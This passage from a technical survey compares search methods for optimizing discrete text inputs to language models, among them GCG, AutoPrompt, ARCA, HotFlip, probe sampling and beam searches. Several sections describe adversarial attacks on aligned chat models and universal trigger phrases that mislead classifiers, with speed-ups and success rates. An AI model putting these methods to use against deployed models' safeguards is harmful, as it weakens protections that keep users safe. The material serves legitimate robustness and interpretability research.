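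This approach needs no backward pass, so it also works with scorers whose weights are secret. But the probabilities contain no information about the score, so the search relies entirely on the exact checks to find replacements that raise it. The probabilities also depend only on the tokens before the replacement, so it may not fit the tokens that follow. Searches can instead include fluency in the score, which a later section covers.

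ADAPT, by Cardoso and colleagues, combines both sources. At each step, it draws candidates from either the 512 tokens with the highest gradient estimates or the language model, chosen with equal probability. The two lists can complement each other, since some useful proposals from the language model rank near the bottom by gradient. Steps that use the language model take less computation, and ADAPT uses the saved computation to keep 20 texts instead of 10.

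### Probe sampling

After all these cuts, the 512 exact checks still take up most of the time in each step. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of these checks by scoring the candidates with a small model first.

1. The small model scores all 512 candidates.
2. At the same time, the large model scores 32 of them, chosen at random. These 32 are the probe set.
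3. The program ranks the probe set by each model's scores and measures how well the two rankings agree.
4. The better they agree, the fewer candidates survive. The survivors are those that the small model scored highest.
5. The large model scores the survivors, and the search takes the best text from the survivors and the probe set together.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

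ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (k(k² − 1)),

where k is the size of the probe set and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate i. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If two models rank four texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8.

The number of survivors is (1 − ρ) × 512/8. With GPT-2 as the small model and a chat version of Llama-2-7B as the large one, the average agreement ρ was 0.45, which leaves 35 survivors. In total, the large model scores about 67 texts instead of 512. The paper's formula first rescales the correlation to run from 0 to 1, but the published code uses it unscaled. The reported average fits the code better, because 0.45 on the rescaled range would mean that the two models slightly disagreed.

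Probe sampling cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, a speed-up of 3.5 times. On Vicuna, another model of the same size, the speed-up was 2.1 times. With the same number of steps, the search succeeded about as often as ordinary GCG or more often. Zhao and colleagues also report a speed-up of 5.6 times, but that run included simulated annealing, a rule for sometimes accepting a worse text. Simulated annealing gave a speed-up of 3.4 times without probe sampling.

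The gains were smaller for prompt writing. AutoPrompt ran 1.8 times as fast, and its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.6% on film reviews and from 69.3% to 68.9% on sentence pairs. APE, in which a language model proposes whole instructions and the search keeps the most accurate, ran 1.8 to 3 times as fast on three benchmarks. Its accuracy rose by about one percentage point on one benchmark and fell by about one point on the other two.

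### When probe sampling fails

Zhao and colleagues varied the settings on 100 validation cases, where ordinary GCG succeeded in 66% and probe sampling with the settings above in 85%. Success fell to 64% when the probe set had only eight texts, too few to measure agreement reliably. It fell to 60% when they kept an eighth as many survivors, about four, which made the search depend almost entirely on the small model. Keeping eight times as many survivors as the settings above gave 79%. With 100 cases, chance could easily explain the gap between 79% and 85%, but not the drop to 60%.

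The choice of small model also mattered, and surprisingly, the one that agreed least with the large model worked best. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2 itself, had an agreement of 0.35 and the highest success rate, 91%. Flan-T5 had the highest agreement, 0.61, but with it the search succeeded in only 57% of cases, fewer than without probe sampling.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 did badly because it is so different from Llama 2. The formula may have made this worse. It uses the correlation over the whole probe set, which is mostly mediocre candidates, but the search depends on how well the small model identifies the few best. A model that ranks the mediocre candidates correctly but misplaces the best gets a high correlation, so the formula keeps fewer candidates.

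If the two rankings are unrelated, the method keeps only 64 of the 512 candidates and checks them along with the probe set. Those 64 are little better than a random choice, so the step becomes ordinary GCG with fewer than 100 candidates.

Probe sampling also needs a small model that can measure the same quantity as the large one. Smaller language models can estimate the probability of an answer, but they don't contain the large model's neurons or other internal features.

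## Greedy search, one token at a time

Once a search has cut a million possible swaps to a few hundred candidates, it checks them, moves to one of the resulting texts and starts again. The main gradient-guided methods all repeat this loop, but they differ in which positions may change at each step and in whether a candidate must beat the current text to replace it.

### The common loop

```
x ← starting text;  best ← x
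repeat until the stopping rule applies:
    estimate:   compute the gradient of the score at x
    shortlist:  pick candidate swaps at the positions that may change
    check:      compute the exact score of each candidate
    accept:     c ← highest-scoring candidate
                if the acceptance rule allows c, then x ← c
    record:     if F(x) > F(best), then best ← x
return best
```

Suppose the current text scores 0.40 and the program has two candidates at each of three positions, with these exact scores.

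| Position | One candidate | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

A search over all positions picks the text that scores 0.52. A search limited to position 1 picks the text that scores 0.47, and one limited to position 3 raises the score by only 0.01.

This comparison alone doesn't show that the open search is better, because it made six checks and each of the others made two. With six checks, a search that takes the positions in turn could improve all three. If the gains added up, it would reach 0.40 + 0.07 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.60, while the open search would still be at 0.52. In real texts the gains rarely add up exactly, because each swap changes the value of the others. Taking the positions in turn also requires computing three gradients instead of one.

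Four methods illustrate the main ways to implement the loop. The oldest, gibbs-enum, comes from *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (He and Glass, 2018). The table gives typical settings.

| Method | Position that may change | Exact checks per step | Can accept a lower score | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gibbs-enum | Each in turn | 100 | No | After a full sweep with no gain |
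| AutoPrompt | One per step | 10 or 100 | Depends on the version | After a set number of steps |
| ARCA | Each in turn | 32 | Yes | On success, or after 50 sweeps |
| GCG | Any | 512 | Yes | After a set number of steps |

### Sweeping through the positions

Gibbs-enum is the search He and Glass used to find out whether any input would make a dialogue model give a chosen reply. It starts at the first word of the input, uses the gradient there to pick the 100 most promising words, and tries each one. It keeps a replacement only if the score rises, then computes a new gradient for the next position. It sweeps through the input repeatedly until a full pass brings no gain, or for at most 50 passes. He and Glass ran it from ten random starting texts and kept the best result.

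The search can stop after a sweep that changes nothing, because another sweep would compute the same gradients, check the same words and reject them all again. The final text may still not be a local optimum, since with a vocabulary of 30,000 words the sweep leaves more than 99% of the possible swaps unchecked.

The weight of each word in the score can change during the search. Once the model's first choice for a word of the reply is correct, that word counts for very little in the score, so further gains come mainly from fixing the words that are still wrong. If a later swap makes that choice wrong again, the word regains its full weight.

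A search like this can fail because no suitable input exists. To rule that out, He and Glass collected 500 different replies that each model had given to real messages from a technical support chat, then gave the search only the replies. At least one input was known to produce each reply, so any miss was a failure of the search. The search found an input that reproduced the reply word for word in 65% of cases on one model and 82.8% on a second model, which could focus on particular input words while writing. More starting texts and longer shortlists both helped at first, but on the weaker model the success rate soon levelled off at about 60%.

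On the second model, a continuous relaxation that optimised the one-hot vectors directly reached 63.4% of the replies, but it reached none after the vectors were rounded to real words.

He and Glass used Gibbs-enum to search for inputs that would make the models produce strings of randomly chosen common words. They tried 500 strings for each of three sets of conversations and never succeeded. They conclude that the models can't be manipulated arbitrarily. That is plausible, because the models had learned to write grammatical replies, but nobody knows whether inputs that produce the random strings exist.

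ARCA, by Jones and colleagues, is also a sweep, but it can change the model's output as well as the prompt. This helps when the user wants an output with some property, such as being in English, and doesn't mind which output it is. The program looks for a prompt x and an output o with a high value of φ(x, o), which measures the property. The model must also really continue x with o. That condition is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient, and ARCA replaces it with the log-probability of the output:

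F(x, o) = φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. If p(o | x) is above one half, the condition is sure to hold for a model that always picks its most likely next token. The probability of the output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each of those must also be above one half, and no other token can then be more likely. In practice, Jones and colleagues found that the condition often held at much lower probabilities.

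At an output position, ARCA computes the token's own probability exactly, so it uses the gradient only to estimate the token's effect on the output that follows. In the language task, φ was also exact, because it was a sum of per-token values that the program could look up.

Suppose tokens A and B have equal φ, and λ is 1. At this position, A has a log-probability of −1 and B has −6. The gradient estimate of the effect on the later tokens is 0.5 for A and 2 for B. ARCA adds the two parts, so A scores −0.5 and B scores −4. A ranking by gradient alone would put B first, although the model would hardly ever write B there.

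ARCA then computes the exact score for each of the 32 highest-rated tokens and takes the best. The published pseudocode does not compare this token with the current one, so the score can fall unless the current token is among the 32. The search ends as soon as the model continues the prompt with the output and φ exceeds a chosen threshold.

Jones and colleagues had no list of outputs known to be reachable, so in one experiment with fixed outputs they also calculated success rates over only the outputs that at least one run of any method had reached. For three-token outputs on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded in 58% of these cases and AutoPrompt in 29%. This measure is fair for comparing the methods, but it probably overstates all their success rates, because it leaves out any reachable output that every run missed.

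### One position per step, with fresh data

A sweep updates every position equally often. AutoPrompt also works on one position at a time, but its prompt must work for thousands of examples, so each step uses new batches of them. Shin and colleagues start with a blank marker in every free position and test the prompt on held-out data after every step.

*Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) uses a later version, which picks the position at random, to write prompts that help a model represent how two words are related. This version ignores any candidate that doesn't improve on the current score.

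Choosing positions at random covers them less evenly than a sweep does. With 20 free positions, random choice takes about 72 steps on average to visit every position at least once, while a sweep takes 20.

Shin and colleagues tested the search on a harmless task, sentiment analysis. They compared the prompts it found with a handwritten prompt, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, and fine-tuning, which trains the model's own weights on the task.

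| Model | Handwritten prompt | Classifier on internal vectors | Found prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 83.4% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 88.8% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

The search for prompt tokens does not account for all of RoBERTa's gain over the handwritten prompt. The handwritten prompt used one word per label, "fantastic" or "terrible". For the prompts found by search, a separate procedure chose the label words, and Shin and colleagues tried up to five per label. Going from one word to three raised accuracy on held-out reviews by about ten percentage points for RoBERTa and five for BERT. The extra label words could therefore explain all of RoBERTa's 6.2-point advantage, but they are less likely to explain BERT's 19.1-point advantage.

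The number of free tokens made little difference, even though each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary. Three tokens may be enough for this task, or greedy search may be unable to make use of more.

On a harder task, RoBERTa had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a prompt found by search, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 84% for a fine-tuned BERT. On two further tasks, one of them recognising paraphrases, neither prompts found by search nor handwritten ones did much better than chance.

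The search also found prompts for retrieving facts from BERT. BERT's top-ranked answer was correct for 43.3% of facts with these prompts, compared with 31.1% with handwritten ones and 34.1% with the best single prompts from an earlier automated method. The change from handwritten prompts varied widely by type of fact. Accuracy rose from 0.75% to 55.42% for the type of music an artist plays, but fell from 73.93% to 40.17% for the country or region that a city is the capital of.

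The capital-city result is surprising because the handwritten prompt puts only four words, "is the capital of", between the two names. The search had at least five free positions, so it could have produced a nearly identical prompt. It had only 310 training facts for this relation, compared with 1,000 for music, and may have found tokens that fit those facts better than the handwritten wording did. It may also never have tried anything close to that wording. Shin and colleagues call AutoPrompt "sometimes brittle" and attribute this to its greedy search through so many possible phrases.

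### Candidates from every position

GCG draws its candidates from all positions, so it does not need to choose one in advance. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared it with AutoPrompt in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. With the same number of exact checks per step, GCG matched fixed target strings in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%.

The probable reason is that checking more tokens at one position soon stops helping. At some positions the current token may already be good, or no replacement may help until another part of the text has changed. If only four of the 20 positions currently offer any improvement, and 5% of the shortlisted tokens at those four would raise the score, a search that picks one position at random wastes 80% of its steps, however many tokens it checks there. Under the same assumptions, each candidate in GCG's sample,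 drawn from across all 20 positions, has a 1% chance of being an improvement, so a sample of 512 contains at least one improvement more than 99% of the time.

This advantage doesn't depend on how the program ranks the tokens. Zou and colleagues expect that a version of ARCA that could change any token would improve on GCG, because ARCA ranks tokens better.

GCG samples all positions with equal probability, but ADAPT, by Cardoso and colleagues, can sample later positions more often. This suits their task because they measure a feature's activation at the last token.

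When Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to activate features, the starting text also strongly affected whether the search found a good prompt. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) adds warm starts to GCG, so the search begins from a text that is already promising.

### When the best candidate is worse than the current text

Strict hill climbing accepts only improvements. GCG as published is not strict hill climbing, because it moves to the best candidate in its sample even if that candidate scores below the current text. If the text in the earlier example scores 0.52 and the best new candidate 0.50, gibbs-enum keeps the old text, while GCG takes the new one.

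The two rules behave alike early in a search but differently later. A poor starting text has many possible improvements, so GCG's score rises at almost every step. As the text gets better, improvements become rare and the score often falls. When 1% of the shortlisted swaps are improvements, a random sample of 512 misses them all only 0.6% of the time, but this rises to about 60% when 0.1% are improvements and about 95% when 0.01% are.

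A strict search with random sampling would stay at 0.52 and draw another sample. Its score never falls, but it can get stuck. GCG keeps moving, and it seldom returns immediately to the text it just left, because undoing the last swap requires drawing the previous token at the same position. This happens in about 10% of samples if that token is on the shortlist.

Because the score can fall between steps, the last text may not be the best. If the scores over five steps are 0.40, 0.52, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.53, a program that returns its final text returns one that scores 0.02 below the best. The published listing of GCG returns the final text. Storing the best text so far fixes this without extra forward passes, since the program has already computed every score.

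Williams and colleagues used GCG to find prompts that match a picture. They ran it for 3,000 steps and returned the prompt with the highest image similarity from the whole run. They did the same with a random search, which draws its replacement tokens without a gradient but also moves to the best candidate in each batch. ADAPT goes further and keeps improving its best texts. It divides its texts into groups and reserves places for the best text each group has found so far, so a run of bad steps can't push those texts out.

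The stored score can be compared with new ones only while the scorer stays the same. When one text has to work for many examples, Zou and colleagues start with one example and add the next once the text succeeds on all the current ones. A text might score 0.9 on the first example and average 0.7 over five, yet still be better than any found before. The program should therefore rescore its stored text whenever it adds an example.

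### False improvements from small batches

A similar problem arises when each step scores candidate texts on a different batch of examples. A candidate can win because it suits that batch, even if it is no better overall.

Even a strict search, which accepts a swap only if it improves the score on the batch, often accepts swaps that bring no real gain. If ten candidates are exactly as good as the current text, and the scores of all eleven texts vary equally from batch to batch, each text is equally likely to score highest. The search therefore accepts a swap with no real gain ten times in eleven. With 100 such candidates, it does so 99% of the time.

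Accepting an equally good text does no harm, but noise in the measured score can also lead the search to accept a worse one. Suppose a swap lowers the score by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across examples. On a batch of n examples, the measured change has a standard error of 0.3/√n. The settings that Shin and colleagues released for AutoPrompt use 56 examples per batch for fact retrieval, which gives a standard error of 0.04. The harmful swap then looks like an improvement about 23% of the time. For sentiment analysis, the program combines 30 batches of 24 reviews at each step, or 720 reviews, which reduces the standard error to 0.011. The same swap then looks like an improvement only about 0.4% of the time.

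Larger batches take more computation, but the search can avoid part of the noise with little extra work. Some batches contain harder examples than others, so if a candidate is scored on a new batch and the current text on an old one, the difference between their scores partly reflects the difficulty of the examples. Scoring both on the same batch removes most of this error and adds only one more text to the check.

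The program can also use what it learned from earlier batches. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) analyses this choice for a different kind of search, in which a language model criticises a prompt and rewrites it. In its model, earlier batches give each prompt an estimated score μ, whose error has variance τ². A new batch gives a score v with noise of variance σ². The standard formula for combining them is

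best estimate = (σ²μ + τ²v) / (σ² + τ²).

If the new batch is noisy, with σ² three times τ², the old estimate gets three quarters of the weight. A prompt with an earlier estimate of 0.60 and a new score of 0.70 then has a combined estimate of 0.625. It ranks below a prompt with 0.66 on both, even though it scored higher on the new batch.

Storing the best text makes the problem worse if the program relies on batch scores, because the highest of 1,000 noisy scores was probably inflated by chance. AutoPrompt therefore chooses its final prompt on held-out data. Choosing from many prompts could still favour one that scored well by chance, but the sentiment results show no sign of this. RoBERTa's accuracy was 91.2% on the held-out reviews and 91.4% on the test reviews, which the search did not use.

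## Beam search over edits, positions and continuations

Greedy search usually discards a swap that raises the score only in combination with another. Beam search keeps several texts, so it can keep the first swap long enough to try the second. The term "beam search" covers four designs that store different things and rank them differently, so evidence about one doesn't always apply to the others.

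| What the beam holds | Where new candidates come from | What the ranking uses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of edits to one text | Gradient estimates | Sum of estimated gains |
| Versions of a text, changed up to some position | Gradient shortlist for the next position | Exact scores |
| Unfinished texts | A language model's likely next tokens | Exact scores of the unfinished texts |
| A pool of complete texts | Swaps at any position | Exact scores |

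### What the beam holds

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, keeps sequences of edits. Write x₀ for the original text, x₁ for the text after the first change c₁, and x₂ for the text after the first two. The search rates a sequence of three changes by

rating = g(x₀, c₁) + g(x₁, c₂) + g(x₂, c₃),

where g(x, c) is the gradient's estimate of what change c would add to the score of text x. Because the program computes a new gradient after each change, the later terms take account of the earlier changes. But every term is still an estimate, and the errors can add up along the sequence.

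Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, searched for small spelling changes that make a translation model go wrong. They rated each candidate by the true score of the text so far plus the estimated gain from the next edit, which gave better results than adding up the estimates for every edit. Suppose edit A has an estimated gain of 3 but a true gain of 1, edit B has an estimated and true gain of 2, and the best next edit adds an estimated 1 in either case. Adding the estimates ranks A first, with 4 against 3 for B, while using the true gain for the first edit ranks B first, with 3 against 2 for A. This rating takes no extra passes, because the model has to run on each text anyway to compute the next gradient.

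The estimates were rough in the same experiments. When the program changed one character in every word of German test sentences, the estimated increases in the loss had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the true increases.

Wallace and colleagues used a beam over positions to search for a few words to put in front of any text. The program goes through the positions from left to right. At each one, it tries the top-rated tokens in every phrase it has kept, scores the new phrases exactly on a batch of examples, and keeps the best ones up to the beam width. With a width of 5 and 20 candidate tokens, it scores 100 phrases per position and keeps five.

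A continuation search starts with a few tokens or none and adds more on the right, rather than editing a complete text. BEAST, a method from 2024, keeps k₁ unfinished texts, samples k₂ next tokens for each from a language model's predictions, scores all k₁ × k₂ results and keeps the best k₁. When Cardoso and colleagues used BEAST to activate features, they kept 128 texts and sampled 32 tokens for each, so the search scored 4,096 candidates per step. Ben-Tov and Sharif put adversarial decoding in the same class as BEAST.

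*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) used an earlier search of this kind to find fluent text that a model wrongly rates as similar in meaning to an unrelated target text. The search ranked unfinished texts by both their probability and their similarity to the target. Measuring the similarity exactly would have taken a separate forward pass for every possible next word. The program instead took a few gradient steps on a mixture of words standing in for the next one, and used the result to raise the probability of words that would increase the similarity.

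Pool methods keep complete texts and can change any position at any step. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses one to make test sentences harder for translation models. Its score combines a trained estimate of difficulty with a measure of grammaticality. The program starts from a real sentence, builds up a pool of 50 texts, and separately tries 64 random swaps from gradient shortlists in each text. The best of the roughly 3,200 results enter the next pool, whichever texts they came from.

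### A beam on nine texts

The effect of width is easiest to see in a case small enough to write out. Suppose a text has two positions and the vocabulary contains only a, b and c. The nine texts have these scores:

| First token | Second token a | Second token b | Second token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| b | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| c | 4.4 | 1 | 4 |

A swap moves along a row or a column. The search starts at aa, which is a local optimum because everything else in its row and column scores less than 5. The best text, bb, is two swaps away, through either ab or ba. At each step the program checks all neighbours of the texts it holds and keeps the best of the neighbours and current texts.

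| Width | Kept after step 1 | Kept after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aa | aa |
| 2 | aa, ac | aa, ac |
| 3 | aa, ac, ca | aa, ac, ca |
| 4 | aa, ac, ca, ab | bb, aa, ac, ca |

With widths 1 to 3, the beam is the same after step 2 as after step 1, so running the search for longer doesn't help. The beam leaves out ab, which scores 3, because ac and ca score 4.5 and 4.4, although neither of them has bb as a neighbour. Width 4 is just enough to include ab, and the search then finds bb at the next step.

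The result also depends on the program ranking current texts together with their neighbours. If it kept only new texts, a beam of three would hold ac, ca and ab after the first step and reach bb at the second. Narrower beams would still fail. Width 1 would alternate between aa and ac, and width 2 would alternate between the pair ac and ca and the pair aa and cc.

Keeping a current text in the beam takes up a place but protects the best score found so far. *BeamAttack* (2023), which replaces words in an existing text, merges the previous step's texts with the new candidates before choosing. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a search where a language model rewrites sections of a prompt. It proves that the best score in the beam then never falls, provided the program stores each text's score instead of measuring it again on new examples.

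A left-to-right beam over positions does no better on these nine texts. With a width of 2, it drops ba after the first position because ba scores only 2, keeps aa and ca, and finishes at aa. With a width of 3, it keeps every option for the first token, so it finds bb only by checking all nine texts.

### When a wider beam helps

In experiments on real models, the benefit of a wider beam ranges from almost nothing to a large improvement. It helped in HotFlip, where Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam of ten and let the search change at most 10% of an article's characters. The attack succeeded over 90% of the time against the news classifier at 0.9 confidence. Greedy search did worse, especially when the classifier had to be confident in the wrong answer. At a confidence of 0.5, beam search changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

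Some of this advantage may come from errors in the estimates. HotFlip's greedy search keeps only the edit with the highest estimated score, which can be a bad one, whereas a beam of ten also keeps nine alternatives.

Wallace and colleagues, who checked their candidates exactly, found that a wider beam brought little or no improvement for classifiers, and they used a width of 1 for most of those searches. A wider beam helped considerably for reading comprehension, where the model answers a question by picking out a few words from a paragraph, and they used a width of 5. They searched for words to put around a chosen answer so that the model would pick that answer for any question of one type, such as "where" questions.

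The likely explanation is interaction between tokens. For two swaps, interaction is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither).

In the nine-text example, changing aa to bb has an interaction of 9 − 2 − 3 + 5 = 9, while changing aa to cc has an interaction of only 4 − 4.4 − 4.5 + 5 = 0.1. If all interactions were zero, the best text would contain the best token at each position, and greedy search would find it by improving one position at a time. A beam is useful when a swap lowers the score on its own but raises it when combined with another swap.

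The classification results suggest that the added words interact only weakly. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a single added word often brought accuracy close to zero, and a search over one position has no combinations to find. In sentiment classification, accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with one added word and 13% with ten. We would expect this if each word lowered accuracy by itself, though it doesn't rule out interaction.

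In reading comprehension, word order mattered. Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words before and after the chosen answer ten times and measured how often the model still picked it.

| Question type | Average of ten shuffles | Best shuffle | Original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 34.8% | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| When | 21.2% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Who | 27.8% | 30.7% | 34.4% |
| Why | 1.7% | 6.5% | 31.6% |

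The table shows that how much a word contributes depends on where it stands. This doesn't prove that the words interact, because a word might contribute more next to the answer whatever the other words are. For three of the four question types, at least one other order worked nearly as well as the original, so the search had more than one good arrangement to find.

Widening the beam also added little in a larger benchmark with exact scores. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) replaced words with synonyms to change a classifier's label, and held the set of allowed replacements fixed while they varied the search. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the strictest set of synonyms, the success rate was 39.5% for greedy search, 42.0% for a width of 4 and 42.7% for a width of 8. A width of 8 needed about seven times as many checks as greedy search. Across 15 combinations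 of model, dataset and synonym source, it raised success by 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points over greedy search.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular. In a submodular problem, a change never adds more to the score after other changes than it would have before them. If, in addition, no change lowers the score, greedy search is guaranteed at least a fixed share of the best possible gain. Synonym replacement may be an unusually easy case, since a synonym alters the meaning of the words around it less than an arbitrary token does. A search that can use any token in the vocabulary allows more combinations like bb.

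Beam search also changed slightly fewer words than greedy search. On the same Yelp reviews, it changed 3.20% of the words in the successful texts with a width of 8, compared with 3.41% for greedy search. This matters in a robustness test, where the aim is to find the smallest change that misleads the model.

### How the beam fills with near-duplicates

The texts in a beam can be very similar. Two texts made from the same parent by one swap each differ in at most two tokens, and their scores tend to be close to the parent's. The descendants of the best text therefore outrank the other texts and may soon fill the beam. The search then explores little more than greedy search would, while checking many times as many candidates.

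Exact duplicates are worse but easy to prevent. In the nine-text example with a width of 3, aa turns up three times in the second step, once as a current text and once each as a neighbour of ac and ca. A program that didn't remove copies would fill the beam with aa. Removing near-duplicates requires deciding how different two texts should be.

In the pseudocode published by Kalikman and colleagues, the pool of 50 consists of the 35 best candidates and 15 drawn at random from the rest. They also bar changes at any position that changed in either of the last two steps, which stops the search from repeatedly altering the same few words.

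Randomness would help in the nine-text example. If a beam of three keeps aa and ac and fills the third place at random from ca, ab and ba, it has a two in three chance of finding bb at the next step, because ab and ba are both neighbours of bb.

It is less clear how much the random places contribute in practice. The search lowered the average quality of translations from 0.93 to 0.82 on an automatic scale, while paraphrasing the sentences lowered it only to 0.88. Paraphrasing differs too much from the search for this comparison to isolate the effect of the pool. The score also penalises texts that drift from the pool's average meaning, which discourages variety.

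Acharya and colleagues reserve places in the beam by ancestry. The program first selects the highest-scoring texts, then goes down the ranking and accepts the first text that comes from a different line of descent and reaches a set fraction of the best score. Since every text descends from the same starting prompt, in practice the rule only requires a different immediate parent.

Reserving a place for a text with a different parent is a weak form of variety. On the nine texts, with two ordinary places and one reserved, no text in the first step has a different parent, so the reserved place goes to ca on its score. In the second step it can go to cc, a child of ac, but bb is not a neighbour of cc either. A rule about parentage would have to let in much lower-scoring texts to help here.

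Another option is to run the searches separately, so that the texts never compete. EPO, the method that Thompson and colleagues used to study neurons, instead keeps a pool in which each place weights activation and fluency differently, and any text can compete for any place. Cardoso and colleagues compared EPO with the best of six separate GCG searches, which reached a higher activation on 63.2% of features. They attribute this partly to EPO's pool quickly converging on minor variations of one prompt. EPO was also at a disadvantage because it optimised for fluency as well, which the comparison didn't count.

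### Early tokens in continuation searches

Another weakness of continuation search is that it never changes a token after adding it, so a choice that looked best at the time can commit the search to a poor path. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) calls this the garden-path problem. Beam search keeps some alternatives open, but drops them when their scores fall behind.

A wider beam can end with a lower-scoring text. Suppose the one-token text a scores 5 and b scores 4. The best extension of a scores 6 and leads to a final score of 10. Two extensions of b score 8 and 7, but no text that starts with b scores above 9. Greedy search keeps only a and reaches 10. A beam of two first keeps both a and b, then keeps the two extensions of b and drops the extension of a, so its final score is at most 9.

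*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a continuation beam to find natural-sounding prompts that lead an image generator to produce biased pictures. The first token largely steered what followed, so the program samples it from the language model's full distribution instead of taking the most likely tokens. An ordinary beam would also return the same prompt every time, so the program collects a larger pool of likely continuations than it needs, then samples from that pool the ones it will score.

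The score of an unfinished text may be a poor guide to the score of the finished one. In *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, Papay and Klinger (2026) studied this problem in grid beam search, which makes a language model write text containing required words. The method compares unfinished texts that contain the same number of required words, even if the words differ. A text that has already used a rare required word therefore looks less probable than one that has used only common ones, although the second text must still include the rare word.

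In one example, the text must contain four given words, and the most probable text begins with the rarest of them. A beam search of width three drops that beginning at the first step, because the other three words are more probable as first words, so it can't find the most probable text.

Their remedy is to subtract from each text's log-probability an estimate of how much the missing words will lower it, based on how common those words are. They tested it on 1,000 sets of five random words. The average negative log-probability, where lower is better, fell from 60.81 to 60.48. A much larger search, with a separate beam for each combination of used words, reached 58.40, so the remedy closed about a seventh of the gap. In a second test, with a larger model and words that belong together, the improvement was more than one unit, which typically makes the text at least 2.7 times as probable.

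The remedy works because the program has a list of the words still to come. A search for text that activates a neuron has no such list, so it would need another way to estimate what an unfinished text could become.

Continuation searches also stop when the text is long enough. A ten-token text takes ten steps, and any further computation can only go towards a wider beam or a new start. A search that swaps tokens can keep improving the same text, which may be why continuation beams lead early in comparisons at equal computation and then level off.

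One way around this is to revise the finished text. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reconstructs a text from its embedding, a single vector for the whole text. A continuation beam first searches for fluent text whose vector is close to the target. A separate model then corrects the result using several of the beam's candidates. The correction significantly increased word overlap with the original text for every embedding model tested, even though the correction model was trained on errors from only one of them. The correction model isn't given the target vector when it generates text, so it can repair the wording but can't directly optimise similarity to the target.

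### ADAPT: a beam to start, swaps to finish

ADAPT, by Cardoso and colleagues, combines a beam with token swaps to find text that activates a feature in Gemma 2 2B. The beam provides good starting texts, because GCG's results depend heavily on where it starts. In 62% of cases in a test on 50 mostly difficult features, starting from text written by a language model gave a higher activation than starting from random tokens.

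ADAPT's first stage runs three separate beam searches from one-token texts. Each search keeps 30 texts and generates 32 new candidates from each (the expansion factor). Adding tokens only on the right would work poorly, because the program measures the activation at the last token. If a feature responds to one particular word, such a search tends to repeat that word, even when a better context before it would raise the activation more. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle. It passes on the best texts from any step, so they may differ in length.

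The second stage runs 25 steps of ADAPT's mixture of gradient-guided and language-model swaps, with a target length of ten tokens. The language-model steps add tokens to texts that are still too short.

ADAPT's groups correspond to the three beams. Each group has two reserved places, which leaves four free places when ADAPT keeps ten texts and 14 when it keeps 20. The free places go to the texts that improve most on their own group's previous best, rather than to those with the highest scores, so a group with low scores can still gain places by improving. No group may take more than twice its proportional share, which prevents the descendants of one successful text from filling the pool.

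ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the 486 features in the main comparison, than EPO on 78.6% and than BEAST on 84.0%. Its average result matched or beat the best of the other methods in all six layers tested. GCG and BEAST often succeeded on different features, which supports combining them.

The comparison doesn't show how much the beam contributed, since ADAPT differs from GCG in its starting texts, source of candidates and rule for keeping texts. The win rates also count a narrow win the same as a large one. But three raters, one of them an author of the paper, found it easier to recognise what a feature responds to from ADAPT's texts than from GCG's. They judged texts for 60 features, with the order varied so that it wouldn't reveal the method.

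## What a search costs in computation

Nearly all of a search's computation goes into running the scorer, so counting forward and backward passes gives a good estimate of the total. A greedy step needs one gradient, which takes a forward and a backward pass, plus one forward pass for each candidate it checks. With 512 candidates, a GCG step takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass.

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, relies on gradients alone, without exact checks. With a beam of width b and r edits, it needs on the order of b·r forward passes and as many backward passes, because it computes a new gradient for each text in the beam after every edit. Checking every change would instead take b·r·L·|V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| the size of the vocabulary. For an article of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of ten and 20 edits, HotFlip needs about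 200 passes in each direction, while checking every change takes 2.8 million forward passes.

### From passes to FLOPs

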